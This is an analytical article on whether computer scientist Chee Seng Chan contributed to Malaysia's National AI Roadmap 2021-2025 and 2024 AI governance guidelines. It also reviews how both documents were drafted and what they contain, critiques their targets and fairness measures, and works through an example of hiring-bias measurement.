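# Chee Seng Chan and Malaysia's national AI roadmap and governance guidelines

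## Chee Seng Chan's post at the science ministry and the record of his part

Chee Seng Chan is a computer scientist and full professor at Universiti Malaya in Kuala Lumpur, where he leads a research group in machine learning and computer vision (software that interprets images). From November 2020 to November 2022 he was an undersecretary, the civil servant who heads a division, at Malaysia's science ministry. The ministry set out the country's approach to artificial intelligence in two documents, a roadmap launched while he was in office and guidelines launched almost two years after he left.

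The Ministry of Science, Technology and Innovation (MOSTI) began in 1973 as the Ministry of Technology, Research and Local Government and has changed its name several times since. It became MOSTI in 2004, was renamed in 2018 when it also covered energy, the environment and climate change, and later became MOSTI again. In its strategic plan for 2021–2025, MOSTI (2021) said it aimed to make Malaysia a high-technology nation by 2030, one that develops technology as well as using it.

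MOSTI's *Malaysia National Artificial Intelligence Roadmap 2021-2025* (2021) sets out six strategies, which cover AI governance, research, digital infrastructure, talent, public awareness and cooperation between government, universities, companies and society. Academics from Universiti Teknologi Malaysia (UTM) led the writing. Its copyright date is 2021, but the ministry did not launch it until August 2022.

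MOSTI's *The National Guidelines on AI Governance & Ethics* is one of two action plans that the ministry started to meet the roadmap's objectives. The guidelines are voluntary and contain separate advice for people who use AI, for policymakers, and for developers and suppliers of AI systems, all based on seven principles for responsible AI.

Chan's posts line up with the two documents as follows.

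| Date | Chan | The two documents |
|---|---|---|
| 16 November 2020 | Becomes undersecretary at MOSTI | |
| 2021 | Serves on the Covid-19 immunisation task force, 3 February to 4 December | The roadmap team surveys organisations and writes the text |
| August 2022 | Still undersecretary | MOSTI launches the roadmap |
| 15 November 2022 | Leaves MOSTI | |
| 6 March 2024 | Becomes dean of his faculty at Universiti Malaya | |
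| 20 September 2024 | Still dean | MOSTI launches the guidelines |
| 10 November 2024 | Ends his term as dean | |

### From the university to the ministry and back

Universiti Malaya's *Curriculum Vitae* for Chan gives the exact dates. He had headed the university's Department of Artificial Intelligence from August 2017 and became deputy dean for research and development in October 2019. He left the deputy dean post on 15 November 2020 and started at MOSTI the next day. The university describes the move as a secondment, and it lasted exactly two years. A shorter version of the CV also lists his civil service grade, Gred Utama C, a senior management grade.

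He was therefore a senior official, though one of thirteen division heads. For ten of his twenty-four months in the post, from February to December 2021, he also served on the Covid-19 Immunisation Task Force, where he led a unit. Those months cover most of the year in which the roadmap team did its work. His CV does not show how he divided his time, so he may still have worked on the roadmap, but the overlap makes a large hidden role in the drafting somewhat less likely.

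Chan came to MOSTI as a technical specialist in AI, which may be what the ministry wanted. His publication list contains no work on AI policy from before or after the secondment. With Lixin Fan and Kam Woh Ng, he developed a way to prove who owns a neural network. The network performs badly without secret "passports", so a thief cannot support a rival claim with a forged watermark. He has since worked on machine unlearning, which removes the influence of particular data from a trained model, and on MalayMMLU, a test of how well language models handle questions in Malay. Of these, only the ownership work, first published in 2019, predates his time at MOSTI. The rest of his earlier work is mostly on image and video analysis, with some medical applications.

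### What his division did

Chan ran the Strategic Data and Technology Foresight Division (in Malay, Bahagian Data Strategik dan Foresight Teknologi). The strategic plan does not state the division's duties separately, but the action plan at the back lists the work MOSTI assigned to it. MOSTI put the division in charge of one of twenty programmes, on developing high technology for local industry. The programme's seven initiatives, none of them on AI, included a review of national priority areas, a national vaccine centre, a remote-sensing satellite programme and work on nanotechnology. MOSTI also named the division as an implementer of seven other programmes, whose work included drafting science policy and building shared databases for the ministry.

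One of those seven programmes was the writing of technology roadmaps. The Strategic Technology and S&T Application Division, known by its Malay initials as TSA, led it, and Chan's division was one of fourteen named implementers. The programme's list of planned documents covers subjects from vaccines and robotics to hydrogen and blockchain but omits the AI roadmap, even though the ministry was preparing it that same year. The plan therefore shows that TSA led roadmap work in general, but not who was responsible for the AI roadmap.

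MOSTI's web page for TSA, *Bahagian Teknologi Strategik dan Aplikasi ST*, lists "enacting, monitoring and reviewing policies and guidelines related to STI" (science, technology and innovation) among the division's responsibilities. A national AI roadmap and a set of AI guidelines both fit that description well. The page is undated and may reflect a later division of labour, but it agrees with the 2021 plan.

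The two divisions also reported to different deputy secretaries general. On the ministry's organisation chart, Chan's division comes under the one for planning and science acculturation (the ministry's term for spreading scientific culture among the public), and TSA comes under the one for technology development. An undersecretary in Chan's position had no line authority over the people who managed the AI roadmap.

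### The names in the credits

The roadmap's acknowledgements first list the ministry's leaders: Khairy Jamaluddin as minister, Siti Hamisah Tapsir as secretary general and Mohd Nor Azman Hassan as deputy secretary general. Five staff members follow under the heading TSA: Nordina Idris, Siti Salmiah Haji Dimyati, Mohd Aniq Firdaus Mohd Yuzaidy, Nubailah Arshad and Airull Azizi Awang Lah. Neither Chan nor his division appears.

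His absence from this list is some evidence that the foresight division was not a partner in the project, because the ministry credited its own people by name and by division. The credits may also follow a single chain of command. The Academy of Sciences Malaysia's *Courtesy Visit to the Chief Secretary to the Government* (2025), a note on a February 2025 meeting, gives Mohd Nor Azman's title as deputy secretary general for technology development. If he already held that post in 2021, the list runs from the minister down through the technology branch to TSA, and Chan worked in the other branch.

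Nine of the twelve authors, who are listed separately, came from UTM. The others came from a Saudi university, the Malaysian technology industry association PIKOM and a company called Seeloz. None came from MOSTI or Universiti Malaya.

The roadmap's technical committee is the one place where Chan could have advised without being credited, because MOSTI listed its members only by organisation and the individuals who attended are unknown. But the twelve entries include neither of Chan's employers. Four universities sat on the committee, and Universiti Malaya was not one of them. It appears only in a long list of bodies that attended the project's online events or answered its survey. The Academy of Sciences Malaysia did have a seat, and Chan had belonged to its network for young scientists since 2015, but nothing else connects him to the seat.

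The acknowledgements name Khairy as minister, but his successor, Adham Baba, wrote the foreword. The ministry most likely wrote the acknowledgements before the change of minister and did not update them, so they would omit anyone who commented on the text between then and the launch in August 2022.

The guidelines are a much weaker test of Chee Seng Chan's involvement, because MOSTI is listed in their acknowledgements as an institution and none of its staff are named. The acknowledgements fill a page with names from UTM, government agencies, companies and consumer groups, and his is not among them. (The two people listed with the surname Chan are Chan Chuey Hwye of the Malaysia Digital Economy Corporation and Yan Xi Chan of the software company Salesforce.) But an official or former official of the ministry could have done a great deal of work on the guidelines without being named.

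This seems to have happened to Airull Azizi Awang Lah, the official with the best claim to the guidelines. He joined the government in 2020 after more than seventeen years in telecommunications and was a principal assistant secretary in TSA. FST's *Airull Azizi Awang Lah*, a speaker biography on a conference organiser's website, says he was on the team that developed the AI roadmap in 2021 and "recently led" the development of the guidelines. Speakers commonly supply their own biographies, so this one calls for some caution. The roadmap's credits confirm that he was on its team. There is no such confirmation that he led the guidelines, but the claim fits TSA's duties, and he was due to speak at a conference in Singapore six days after the launch, when an inflated claim would have been easy to spot.

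Two of the roadmap's authors, Aini Suzana Ariffin and Salwani Mohd Daud, also appear in the guidelines' acknowledgements. They and Airull Azizi are visibly connected to both documents, but Chan is not.

### What Chan and his universities have said

The nearest thing to a claim that Chan had a part in the AI documents is in a biography published by VinUniversity in Hanoi, where he is an affiliate professor. VinUni's *Chee Seng Chan* credits him with contributing at MOSTI to "national-level initiatives in data governance and technology planning". This could refer to the AI roadmap that MOSTI produced in those years, but his division's other work would account for the whole phrase. The division helped to build the ministry's databases, a programme whose stated purpose was to strengthen internal digital governance, and led the review of national priority areas for technology.

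The biography mentions neither document, although it lists trustworthy and responsible AI first among his research interests and the university would have had good reason to mention a national AI roadmap if he had helped to write one. His Universiti Malaya CV also omits both, though it is detailed enough to include his vaccine work, patents and certificates of excellent service. Both profiles were written to show his achievements, so the omissions are some evidence that he did not help to write either document. They are not proof, because people do leave things out of CVs and civil servants often do not claim personal credit for ministry publications.

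There is no known talk or interview in English or Malay in which Chan discusses the roadmap or the guidelines, though Malaysia's Chinese-language press may have published one.

Chan may still have contributed informally to the roadmap, and it would not be surprising if he had. He held senior office while the team wrote it and when the ministry launched it. He was probably among the few senior people at the ministry with a research career in AI, his division had a supporting role in the ministry's roadmaps, and colleagues may well have asked for his opinion. One of the roadmap's eleven proposed projects is also related to his other job. It is an AI system for distributing Covid-19 vaccines, which the team drew up in the year he spent on the immunisation task force. But supply chains were the roadmap's chosen speciality, and the team proposed a similar system of automated procurement and stock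 control for palm oil, so it could have proposed the vaccine project without help from anyone on the task force.

Chan had less opportunity to work on the guidelines than on the roadmap. He stayed at MOSTI for three months after the roadmap's launch and could have taken part in early discussions about what should come next, but the text of the guidelines took shape later. It cites works from 2023 and 2024, lists a 2023 international standard for managing AI systems, and discusses ChatGPT, which OpenAI released fifteen days after Chan left the ministry.

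## How the National AI Roadmap was drafted and what it says

The roadmap began as a university research project. MOSTI's National Science and Research Council gave a grant of RM400,000 (about US$100,000 at the time) to Rose Alinda Alias, an information systems professor at UTM's business school. Work started on 1 December 2020, two weeks after Chan arrived at the ministry. Alias and Puteh's *UTM Experts Entrusted by MOSTI to Develop the National Artificial Intelligence (AI)* lists four UTM experts on her team: Ali Selamat and Salwani Mohd Daud for AI, Aini Suzana Ariffin for policy and Marlia Puteh for communication.

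Three consultants from outside the university joined them. Dzaharudin Mansor represented the industry association PIKOM while working as national technology officer at Microsoft Malaysia. Amir Razelan was chief executive of Seeloz, a Silicon Valley company that sells software for automating supply chains. Matthew Mavak was an independent consultant.

The team planned to finish in three months but took about six, working entirely online because of Malaysia's Covid-19 restrictions. UTM says 20 of its staff from five faculties took part. The team ran a three-week national survey, a conference, four focus groups and ten consultations with industry. The Asia Society, an American policy and cultural organisation, dates the drafting to between December 2020 and March 2021, which probably refers to the main draft. The team presented its governance strategy at an online town hall on 15 March 2021,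 and Jamil (2021) reported in July that the team had recently finished the roadmap and presented it to MOSTI.

*Adopted MOSTI National Artificial Intelligence Roadmap 2021-2025*, an entry in Digital Policy Alert's database of digital regulation, gives the adoption date as 1 December 2021. Adham Baba publicly launched the roadmap about eight months later, on 9 August 2022, together with four others on electronics, blockchain, advanced materials and robotics. Bernama's *MOSTI launches five Technology Roadmaps* (2022) reported that their common aim was to make Malaysia a developer of technology and less dependent on foreign technology and labour.

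More than 19 months of the five-year plan had passed by the launch. MOSTI could start work before then, but some deadlines in the text had already gone by, including one to set up 11 project consortia within the first year.

### The survey

The team received 173 valid responses to its survey: 77 from companies, 66 from government bodies, 24 from universities and 6 from others. The questions covered budgets, data, staff, research and governance. Respondents placed their organisation at one of four stages, from none to full, for each of nine governance measures.

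Of the organisations surveyed, 58.2% said they had established none of "the right regulations and ethical frameworks to implement AI", and 9.9% said they had established them fully. They had done more about security, but 37.6% had taken no steps to secure their AI systems. MOSTI concluded that most governance work was at an early stage and that the public sector was significantly behind in some respects.

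Not all 173 organisations answered these questions. The governance percentages don't correspond to whole numbers of respondents out of 173, but they do if about 141 answered. On that basis, 58.2% is 82 organisations. The data and infrastructure percentages fit a total of about 133.

The roadmap does not describe how the team chose its 141 respondents. They were probably volunteers, in which case the margin of error for a random sample of that size, about eight percentage points either way, does not apply. The roadmap's target for cloud computing implies that Malaysia has about 1.1 million micro, small and medium-sized businesses, which 77 companies cannot represent. Government bodies made up 38% of the sample, far more than their share of Malaysian organisations.

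Organisations interested in AI were probably more likely to reply, so the national share without any framework may well have been higher than 58%. Some organisations without a framework may not have used AI, and so had no need of one. The survey is therefore decent evidence that rules for AI were rare even among organisations willing to answer questions about it, but it is a poor basis for estimating a national percentage.

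The survey probably had limited influence on the governance strategy. The team carried it out in 2021 and presented the strategy at a town hall in mid-March, at most about seven weeks after the survey ended. They could still revise the text afterwards.

### Strategies, new bodies and projects

The roadmap's vision is a country where AI improves jobs, competitiveness and people's well-being. Its five-year goal is a self-sustaining "AI innovation ecosystem" built jointly by government, universities, industry and society, a collaboration known in the roadmap as the quadruple helix. The six strategies contain 22 initiatives, most with a table of activities, targets and lead agencies.

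The tables divide the work into three periods. For most strategies, these are 2021–2022, 2023–2024 and 2025 onwards. For the strategies on infrastructure and the innovation ecosystem, they are 2021 followed by two two-year periods.

Many of the roadmap's targets are very ambitious for the money attached. The team wanted 87,500 educators competent in AI, 50,000 workers retrained and 80% of small and medium-sized businesses using cloud computing. Where the roadmap gives budgets, they are small: RM25 million for AI research in two stages, and RM60.4 million for the innovation ecosystem strategy.

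The team proposed an AI Coordination and Implementation Unit that would be the highest government body on AI, settle disputes and answer directly to the science minister. It listed an empowered unit, able to outlast changes of government, among six conditions for the roadmap's success. But a unit under the science minister has no obvious authority over the finance or communications ministries, and the roadmap gives tasks to both. MOSTI later set up a National Blockchain and Artificial Intelligence Committee to coordinate the work, according to the International Science Council (2025), a global body of scientific organisations.

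The unit's first job would be to form a foresight committee to watch for new technologies. The proposed members included "MOSTI's Technology Foresight division", which is almost certainly the division Chan ran. The team therefore expected his division to help carry out the roadmap, but this is weak evidence that the division helped write it, since an outside team could also have proposed a foresight division for a foresight committee.

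The second new body was the AI innovation hub, or AI-Catalyst. This online hub would host a consortium of companies, researchers, public agencies and community groups for each project. The team hoped that a shared setting with agreed rules on data would remove some of the obstacles that slow AI projects. The team also wanted the hub to pay for itself by the final horizon.

The 11 proposed projects, which the roadmap calls national AI use cases, fall into five areas:

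- Agriculture: a supply chain system for palm oil, and robots and drones for harvesting it.
- Education: personalised learning, automated marking, and a system that matches graduates to jobs.
- Health: vaccine distribution, prevention of heart disease, detection of eye disease, and 3D-printed moulds for treating cleft patients before surgery.
- Transport: automated maintenance of public transport.
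- Public services: automation of routine office work.

Ten of these share a budget of RM50 million. The government's administrative modernisation unit, MAMPU, would pay for the one on public services.

By the roadmap's count, four of the 11 projects deal with supply chains, the field in which the team wanted Malaysia to lead the world. The team argued that other countries had chosen areas such as defence and healthcare, while Malaysia's economy depends on manufacturing, plantations, trade and logistics, and the country has two of Southeast Asia's five top ports. The argument is reasonable, but the head of Seeloz, a supply chain software company, co-wrote the roadmap, and the palm oil and vaccine projects both rely on automated purchasing and stock control, which is close to what Seeloz sold. The roadmap also describes Seeloz as "an emerging global leader" in its field. This does not make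 the choice wrong, but an independent review of the alternatives would have made it more convincing.

The Asia Society raises a different concern about the palm oil projects. Automation could reduce the industry's reliance on forced and undocumented labour, which has been the subject of serious allegations, but it could also give plantation companies more control over low-paid workers. The society argues that an AI ethics code would have to deal with that imbalance of power.

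### The governance strategy

The first strategy addresses the complaint that Malaysia had no central structure for coordinating AI. Agencies planned their projects separately, which wasted money and staff. The team proposed five initiatives in response.

| Initiative | Main targets | Lead agencies and partners |
|---|---|---|
| 1.1 Coordination unit | Reviews of laws and policies, new standards, an investment fund policy, a risk management system, a National AI Park | MOSTI, with the trade and finance ministries and the communications regulator |
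| 1.2 Digital platform for consulting stakeholders | A working platform, later extended to other ministries | MOSTI and MAMPU |
| 1.3 Cybersecurity | Four workshops, two monitoring studies, and security policies for AI in every ministry and agency | MAMPU and the government's security agencies |
| 1.4 AI principles | A code of ethics and guideline, a benchmarking study, two international conferences | Malaysia Digital Economy Corporation (MDEC) |
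| 1.5 Data sharing in government | Data sharing by every ministry and agency, twice as much useful public data, a top-40 place in the Global Open Data Index | MAMPU, MDEC and the communications ministry, with MOSTI for the project consortia |

The strategy has no budget for any of these, which is a serious gap because the plan lists adequate funding for every strategy as a condition of success.

The targets also vary in quality. Those for cybersecurity and data sharing are specific enough for an outsider to check, but the target for the review of laws is "Number of Policy, regulation, guideline reviewed", without specifying how many. The activities listed under the coordination unit cover legal reviews, risk management and the conversion of a technology park. Surprisingly, they do not include creating the unit itself, on which the rest depends, and give no date or steps for doing so.

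The published plan for a code of ethics contained less than the one presented at the town hall. The Asia Society reproduces the version that Aini Suzana Ariffin presented in March 2021. In that version, the government would spend 2021 and 2022 studying codes elsewhere, drafting its own, writing ethical standards for AI and setting up a centre for data ethics. In 2023 and 2024 it would hold a national discussion, then finish the code and distribute it.

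The published table keeps the study and the distribution of the code but drops the centre, the standards and the national discussion. It adds international discussions and a final step in which the coordination unit puts the code into effect. It lists the code as a target but includes no activity for writing it.

In September 2024 the deputy prime minister, Fadillah Yusof, described the new AI governance guidelines as a code of ethics, according to The Star's *Govt to launch AI code of ethics, says Fadillah* (2024). If those guidelines count as the planned code, the government kept to this timetable.

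But in March 2026 the digital minister still listed a National AI Code of Ethics as unfinished work, according to Twentytwo13's *Gobind* (2026). The National AI Office, the government office that coordinates AI policy, dates the final code July 2026 on its *Governance* web page and describes it as a voluntary document that helps organisations apply the guidelines. Since the government now treats the code and the guidelines as separate documents, it is more accurate to say that the code came about a year and a half late, after the roadmap had expired.

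### The seven principles

The roadmap sets out seven principles for responsible AI and explains each in a short paragraph:

- Fairness: AI should not limit anyone's opportunities. A system that advises on treatment, loans or jobs should make the same recommendation to people with similar symptoms, finances or qualifications.
- Reliability, safety and control: systems should work safely and consistently even in unexpected conditions, above all where lives and livelihoods are at stake.
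- Privacy and security: systems must comply with privacy law and protect personal data from theft and misuse.
- Inclusiveness: AI should benefit everyone, including people with disabilities and members of minority groups.
- Transparency: organisations should be open about what they do with people's data and about the risks.
- Accountability: the people who design and deploy AI must answer for how it operates. Internal review boards, as in healthcare, could oversee this.
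- Pursuit of human benefits and happiness: AI is a tool, and its purpose should be to promote human well-being.

These are statements of purpose, and some leave difficult questions unresolved. The account of fairness does not specify which similarities should count. A lender could treat all applicants with the same income alike and still reproduce long-standing income gaps between ethnic groups, which are a current issue in Malaysia. The paragraph on transparency covers the use of personal data but not explanations of how a system reached a decision, which rejected applicants often want.

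The first six principles closely match the six that Microsoft had already published for its own AI work: fairness, reliability and safety, privacy and security, inclusiveness, transparency, and accountability. The example about treatment, loans and jobs also appears in Microsoft's material in nearly the same words. Microsoft's national technology officer was one of the authors, so the company's list is very likely the main source.

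The seventh principle has a more local background. MOSTI connects it to MDEC's proposed National AI Framework, which includes the goal of solving people's problems and improving their quality of life. MDEC had not released that framework when the Asia Society wrote its account.

The principles outlasted the rest of the governance strategy. The law firm Rahmat Lim & Partners (2024) notes that developers and deployers are asked in the 2024 guidelines to adopt the roadmap's seven principles. The names match except that the roadmap lists "Human Benefits" and the 2024 list, as given in the National AI Office's *AI Governance & Policy*, has "Human Benefit". The roadmap also uses the singular in its chapter on education.

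### The 30% growth claim

The roadmap's best-known number is a 30% gain from AI. It comes from a 2018 simulation using data from the consulting firm McKinsey. The simulation put Malaysia's baseline growth at about 4.4% a year and estimated that AI could add 1.2 percentage points, bringing it to 5.6%. That would raise the growth rate by about 27%, which the roadmap rounds up to 30%.

Growth of 5.6% a year instead of 4.4% is a 27% higher growth rate, but after five years it would make Malaysia's economy about 6% larger than it would otherwise have been. The gap would take about 23 years to reach 30%.

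The roadmap's growth target is easy to misread. A chart label reads "additional 30% GDP growth", and the text sets a target of at least a 30% increase in "the GDP growth". The wording is correct if it refers to the growth rate, but many readers will take it to mean output. Media Selangor's *Malaysia’s AI Roadmap 2021-2025 achieves 63 pct completion milestone by third quarter* (2024) reported the deputy science minister, Mohammad Yusof Apdal, as saying that AI should bring "a 30 per cent increase in gross domestic product estimates". The natural reading of his statement is that the economy would be much larger, rather than that it would grow faster.

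Even the correct version is a weak basis for a target. The simulation estimated what AI in general might add to growth, not what the roadmap's programmes would add, so growth of 5.6% would not show that the roadmap had worked. A target set as a share of the growth rate also becomes easier to meet when the economy slows, and makes no sense in a recession. The team proposed an annual assessment of AI's economic impact, which could have tested the estimate against actual results.

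## How the 2024 guidelines were drafted and what they ask

The science minister, Chang Lih Kang, said work on the guidelines began in 2023, according to a report by the technology news site TechNode Global shortly before the launch. MOSTI had planned to publish them in March 2024 but was six months late. The guidelines mention the gazetting of Malaysia's Cyber Security Act on 26 June, so the drafters were still making changes in the middle of that year.

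*Navigating the Future* (2024), an article that MOSTI supplied to the news site Malaysiakini, names an AI Governance and Ethics Task Force alongside the National Blockchain and Artificial Intelligence Committee. In the foreword to the guidelines, the deputy prime minister thanks a working committee of the national committee, and UTM is the only university he names. The task force and the working committee may be the same group. If they are separate, it is unclear how they divided the work.

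The drafters also had a survey from 2021–2022 of 800 people in the Klang Valley, the urban area around Kuala Lumpur. MOSTI reports that 84% disagreed that AI systems were secure, and 92% disagreed with the statement "Study, review and update related AI policies and regulations to accelerate AI development". MOSTI treats this as a reason to write guidelines, but the respondents could have meant either that nobody was reviewing the rules or that nobody should.

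### The contributors

The acknowledgements thank two ministries, MOSTI and the Ministry of Digital, and 48 people.

| Type | People | Where they came from |
|---|---|---|
| Government bodies | 20 | Agencies for cybersecurity, communications, data protection, standards and anti-corruption, the Attorney General's Chambers and others |
| Companies and consultants | 13 | WISE AI (2), Microsoft, Intel, Salesforce, PETRONAS, TIME dotCom, Anhsin Technology and others |
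| Universities | 8 | UTM (6), the Malaysian university UNIMY, Canterbury Christ Church University in England |
| Trade associations | 4 | PIKOM (2), Asia Internet Coalition, US-ASEAN Business Council |
| Civil society and research bodies | 3 | A consumer federation, Khazanah Research Institute, Artificial Intelligence Society Malaysia |

A few of these could be classified differently. PETRONAS, for example, is a state-owned company. By this count, 17 of the 48 came from business and one from consumer groups. The 48 include no trade union or disability organisation, although the guidelines cover both work and inclusiveness.

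A list of names doesn't show who wrote a paragraph, who attended one meeting, or whose advice MOSTI rejected, but the text of the guidelines contains some clues. Two pages include reviewers' comments that somebody evidently pasted in and forgot to remove. In one, which begins "We would appreciate the clarification", a reviewer asks MOSTI to define each principle once because the definitions vary between sections. MOSTI didn't act on the request, and the document still describes the principles in five places. Two versions of the guidelines are in circulation, and both contain the comments, although one is better copy-edited.

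Another stray passage argues that business software suppliers "like Salesforce" often cannot see how customers use their products, so suppliers and customers should divide the duties. Salesforce very likely submitted it. The argument is reasonable, but this division would also limit Salesforce's responsibilities, and readers of national guidelines ought to know who made the argument.

The legal scholar Jaspal Kaur Sadhu Singh, of Canterbury Christ Church University, probably influenced the guidelines' passages on constitutional values and the need for a national framework, which cite her work. Her university lists MOSTI's *National guidelines on AI governance and ethics* (2024) in its catalogue as its own research output.

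All four companies that MOSTI presents as case studies also have staff on the list. The case studies are essentially the companies' descriptions of their own products. WISE AI, which sells identity checks, claims "no bias" in its data collection but gives no figures to support this. Anhsin's school chatbot uses information from pupils' identity cards, and its entry lists MOSTI's approval as pending.

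The day after the launch, The Star's *Expert* (2024) quoted Azree Nazri of Universiti Putra Malaysia calling the policy pivotal. He was also a contributor, through the Artificial Intelligence Society.

### End users: advice and rights

Part A, for end users, is nine pages, while the part for policymakers is 26 and the part for developers and suppliers is 33. MOSTI gives users eight things to do and eight to avoid. For example, users should protect their personal data, keep their knowledge up to date, avoid unreliable sources and not depend solely on AI.

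Some of the advice to users makes little sense for the general public, such as to "start invest in AI" and to comply with the laws affecting AI "in your industry and region". Five of the eight warnings have the same headings as warnings to companies in Part C, so the drafters probably adapted one list from the other.

The consumer rights are more substantial. MOSTI says that consumers must have the right to:

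- know when an algorithm uses their personal information to make offers or decisions, or passes it to others
- object, and receive an explanation
- have their personal data deleted
- deal with a human instead of AI
- obtain redress and compensation for damage
- go to court as a group
- complain to a supervisory authority or take legal action

MOSTI's summary of Malaysia's data protection law covers consent, notice, security and access to one's data, but not explanations of decisions or access to a human. Voluntary guidelines cannot create those rights, and MOSTI doesn't name an authority to hear complaints. It also suggests changes to the law, including mandatory disclosure of AI-generated content and liability for harmful content. The list of rights is therefore best read as proposals for legislation.

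It may also have come from a campaign document. The sentence that introduces it has no subject ("Strongly advocates the following consumer rights"), and the obvious candidate for the missing subject is the one consumer organisation among the contributors.

### Policymakers and the advisory body

Part B defines policymakers broadly. They include ministries and regulators, but also companies and trade associations that set rules for their own supply chains.

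Much of MOSTI's advice to them is to make binding rules. It asks them to require audits for bias, certify systems as reliable, make organisations explain their algorithms and settle in law who is responsible for an AI system. MOSTI warns that a lack of regulation could cost public trust and isolate Malaysia internationally. It probably saw the voluntary guidelines as a stopgap, which would explain why it used them to argue for regulation. It describes existing laws as applying while the federal government develops one specific to AI.

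The practical material in Part B is unreliable:

- **Risk categories.** MOSTI reproduces the European Union's categories without saying whether Malaysia adopts them. The chart lists real-time facial recognition as an unacceptable risk, but it also puts AI that can "understand emotions, and recognize faces" among low-risk everyday uses.
- **Sample checklist.** The entry for privacy repeats the entry for safety word for word, so it has no questions about privacy.
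- **Relevant laws.** The list includes the Adoption Act 1952, which is about adopting children. MOSTI does warn readers not to use the list as a legal reference.

MOSTI also proposes an independent advisory body, starting with a feasibility study. The body could advise ministers, monitor AI developments, set ethical standards, help manage incidents, mediate between the public and developers, and represent Malaysia abroad. It could also "intervene when necessary to protect public interests".

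That is a lot for an advisory body, and MOSTI doesn't explain what powers it would have to intervene. MOSTI also doesn't say who would appoint the members or pay for the work, which matters for a body meant to be free from commercial and political interests. The body's jobs could also conflict, because it would advise on using AI to make Malaysia more competitive while checking that companies behave ethically.

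Later plans divide some of this work. In November 2026 the digital minister, Gobind Singh Deo, told parliament that the government was developing a Malaysia AI Safety Institute for research, testing and safety standards, according to Xinhua's *Malaysia considering measures, response mechanism for high-risk AI, says official* (2026). The institute would operate under another body, AI Malaysia. The proposed AI Governance Bill would make a central authority responsible for enforcement, according to Rahmat Lim's (2026) summary of the government's July 2026 consultation paper.

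### Developers and suppliers

Part C's practical advice begins with a contractor who asks how to follow the principles when the client's contract doesn't require them. MOSTI suggests educating the client, negotiating clauses on ethics and transparency, and showing the benefits through the contractor's own work. This is sensible, but a contractor who needs the job has little bargaining power. Requiring government buyers to include such clauses would have helped more.

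The central advice follows an AI system through four stages.

| Stage | What developers should do | Suggested measures |
|---|---|---|
| Design, data collection and development | Include specialists in law and ethics, obtain data lawfully, check it for bias, document the choice of algorithm | Completeness and accuracy of the data, error rates of the model |
| Testing and validation | Test on new and varied data, look for discriminatory behaviour, correct errors | Accuracy, precision, recall and five others |
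| Deployment | Run a pilot, check compatibility with older systems and compliance with regulations, evaluate users' experience | Speed, uptime, response time |
| Operation and monitoring | Watch for anomalies, assess the system's output and effects regularly | Accuracy, efficiency, robustness, fairness |

Developers should also build in an emergency shut-off, test updates before releasing them, keep records and report on the system's behaviour to users, regulators and the public.

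The sequence is sound, and a small company with no process of its own could use it as a starting point. However, the measures don't always match the advice. Under the guidelines, testers should look for discrimination, but none of the eight measures for that stage compares groups of people. Fairness is measured only once the system is in use, when it may already have harmed people.

### The impact assessment, indices and sample code

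For a fuller check, MOSTI recommends the Responsible AI Impact Assessment (RAIIA), a free spreadsheet hosted by ITechLaw, an international association of technology lawyers. The user describes the project, answers questions on subjects such as accountability, fairness, safety and privacy, and finishes with a summary of the risks. The appendix includes only the form's headings, which don't match Malaysia's seven principles. For example, there is no heading for inclusiveness, and there are extra ones for competition and intellectual property. MOSTI doesn't say who should review the completed form or what result should stop a project.

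MOSTI also offers a six-step risk exercise from the website of NIST, the American standards institute. The exercise's author had hostile attackers in mind, and its first question is how a system could affect "national or homeland security", which is an odd starting point for someone building a school chatbot.

The performance indices are meant to measure how well a system follows each principle. MOSTI twice refers readers to a ninth appendix for examples, but there are only eight appendices, and the examples are in the seventh. Some are relevant, such as the sample for fairness, which compares outcomes between groups, and the one for privacy, which collects users' views.

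Two of the other sample indices do not measure AI systems. The safety index covers air and water quality, pollution and the health of ecosystems, and the happiness index covers transport, education, housing and the environment in cities. A dangerous medical system would score well on both if it were used in a clean, pleasant city. A longer table in Part C lists a few better options, such as safety integrity levels, which engineers use to rate protective systems, but it also includes crime rates and Gross National Happiness. The drafters seem to have collected existing indices with "safety" or "happiness" in their names.

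The sample code of ethics is two pages long and covers working conditions, product safety, discrimination, accountability, confidential information and data protection. It looks like an adapted company policy, because one heading mentions "Our AI" and the code names the European Union's data protection regulation but not Malaysia's own act. If so, that may explain why its instructions are more concrete than most of the guidelines.

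### A worked example: shortlisting job applicants

In an article it supplied to Malaysiakini, MOSTI described hiring as an area where AI can perpetuate bias. A company might, for example, buy a tool that reads job applications and chooses people to interview.

Under the sample code, a company in this position should find out whether the training data could cause discrimination by gender, age, race, religion or several other characteristics. (The printed wording is whether "the developer is trained" with such data.) The company should also ask where the data came from and on what terms, watch for limited or skewed data sets, and require the vendor to follow the guidelines.

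These questions are useful because, if the vendor had trained the tool on ten years of hiring decisions that favoured graduates of two universities, the company would learn that the tool might repeat the pattern. But the code doesn't specify what evidence a vendor should provide, so a vendor could just reply that its data have no bias, as WISE AI does in its case study.

The next step is the fairness index, which, according to MOSTI, can use "the difference in acceptance rates" between groups. The example below uses invented numbers and assumes that everyone on the shortlist meets the job's requirements.

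| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Applicants | 600 | 400 |
| Shortlisted | 180 | 72 |
| Acceptance rate | 30% | 18% |
| Applicants who meet the requirements | 240 | 96 |
| Share of those who are shortlisted | 75% | 75% |

The difference is 12 percentage points. MOSTI sets no threshold, so the company cannot tell whether this is acceptable. The company also doesn't have to report the result, fix the tool or stop using it. American regulators have a rule of thumb that a group's selection rate should be at least four-fifths of the highest group's rate. Here it is three-fifths, which they would count as evidence of discrimination.

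A threshold would not settle which definition of fairness to use. Qualified applicants from both groups have the same 75% chance, so the tool meets the roadmap's definition, under which people with similar qualifications should get the same recommendation. By the sample index, however, it treats the groups unequally. Equal acceptance rates for the same 252 places would mean shortlisting about 151 people from group A and 101 from group B, but only 96 people in group B meet the requirements. The requirements may themselves be unfair, though, for instance if they include a language that the job doesn't need. MOSTI gives no guidance on which definition should take priority.

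One defence of not setting a single limit for everybody is that different industries need different standards. In its launch statement, *Launch of AIGE Guidelines* (Malaysiakini, 2024), MOSTI encouraged industries to write their own guidelines. The defence is fair, but MOSTI could still have required each organisation to choose a limit in advance and explain what it would do if the tool exceeded it.

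The rejected applicants are in a weaker position than the company's customers. The guidelines define end users as people or organisations that use AI products, and here the user is the employer. Part A gives rights to consumers, and the applicants aren't consumers. The transparency principle calls for disclosure and a chance to challenge decisions, but the sample code only has employers notify "employees". MOSTI mentions workers in its preamble, so it probably didn't intend to leave applicants out. Still, no part of the guidelines is specifically about people who are judged by an AI system but never use it.

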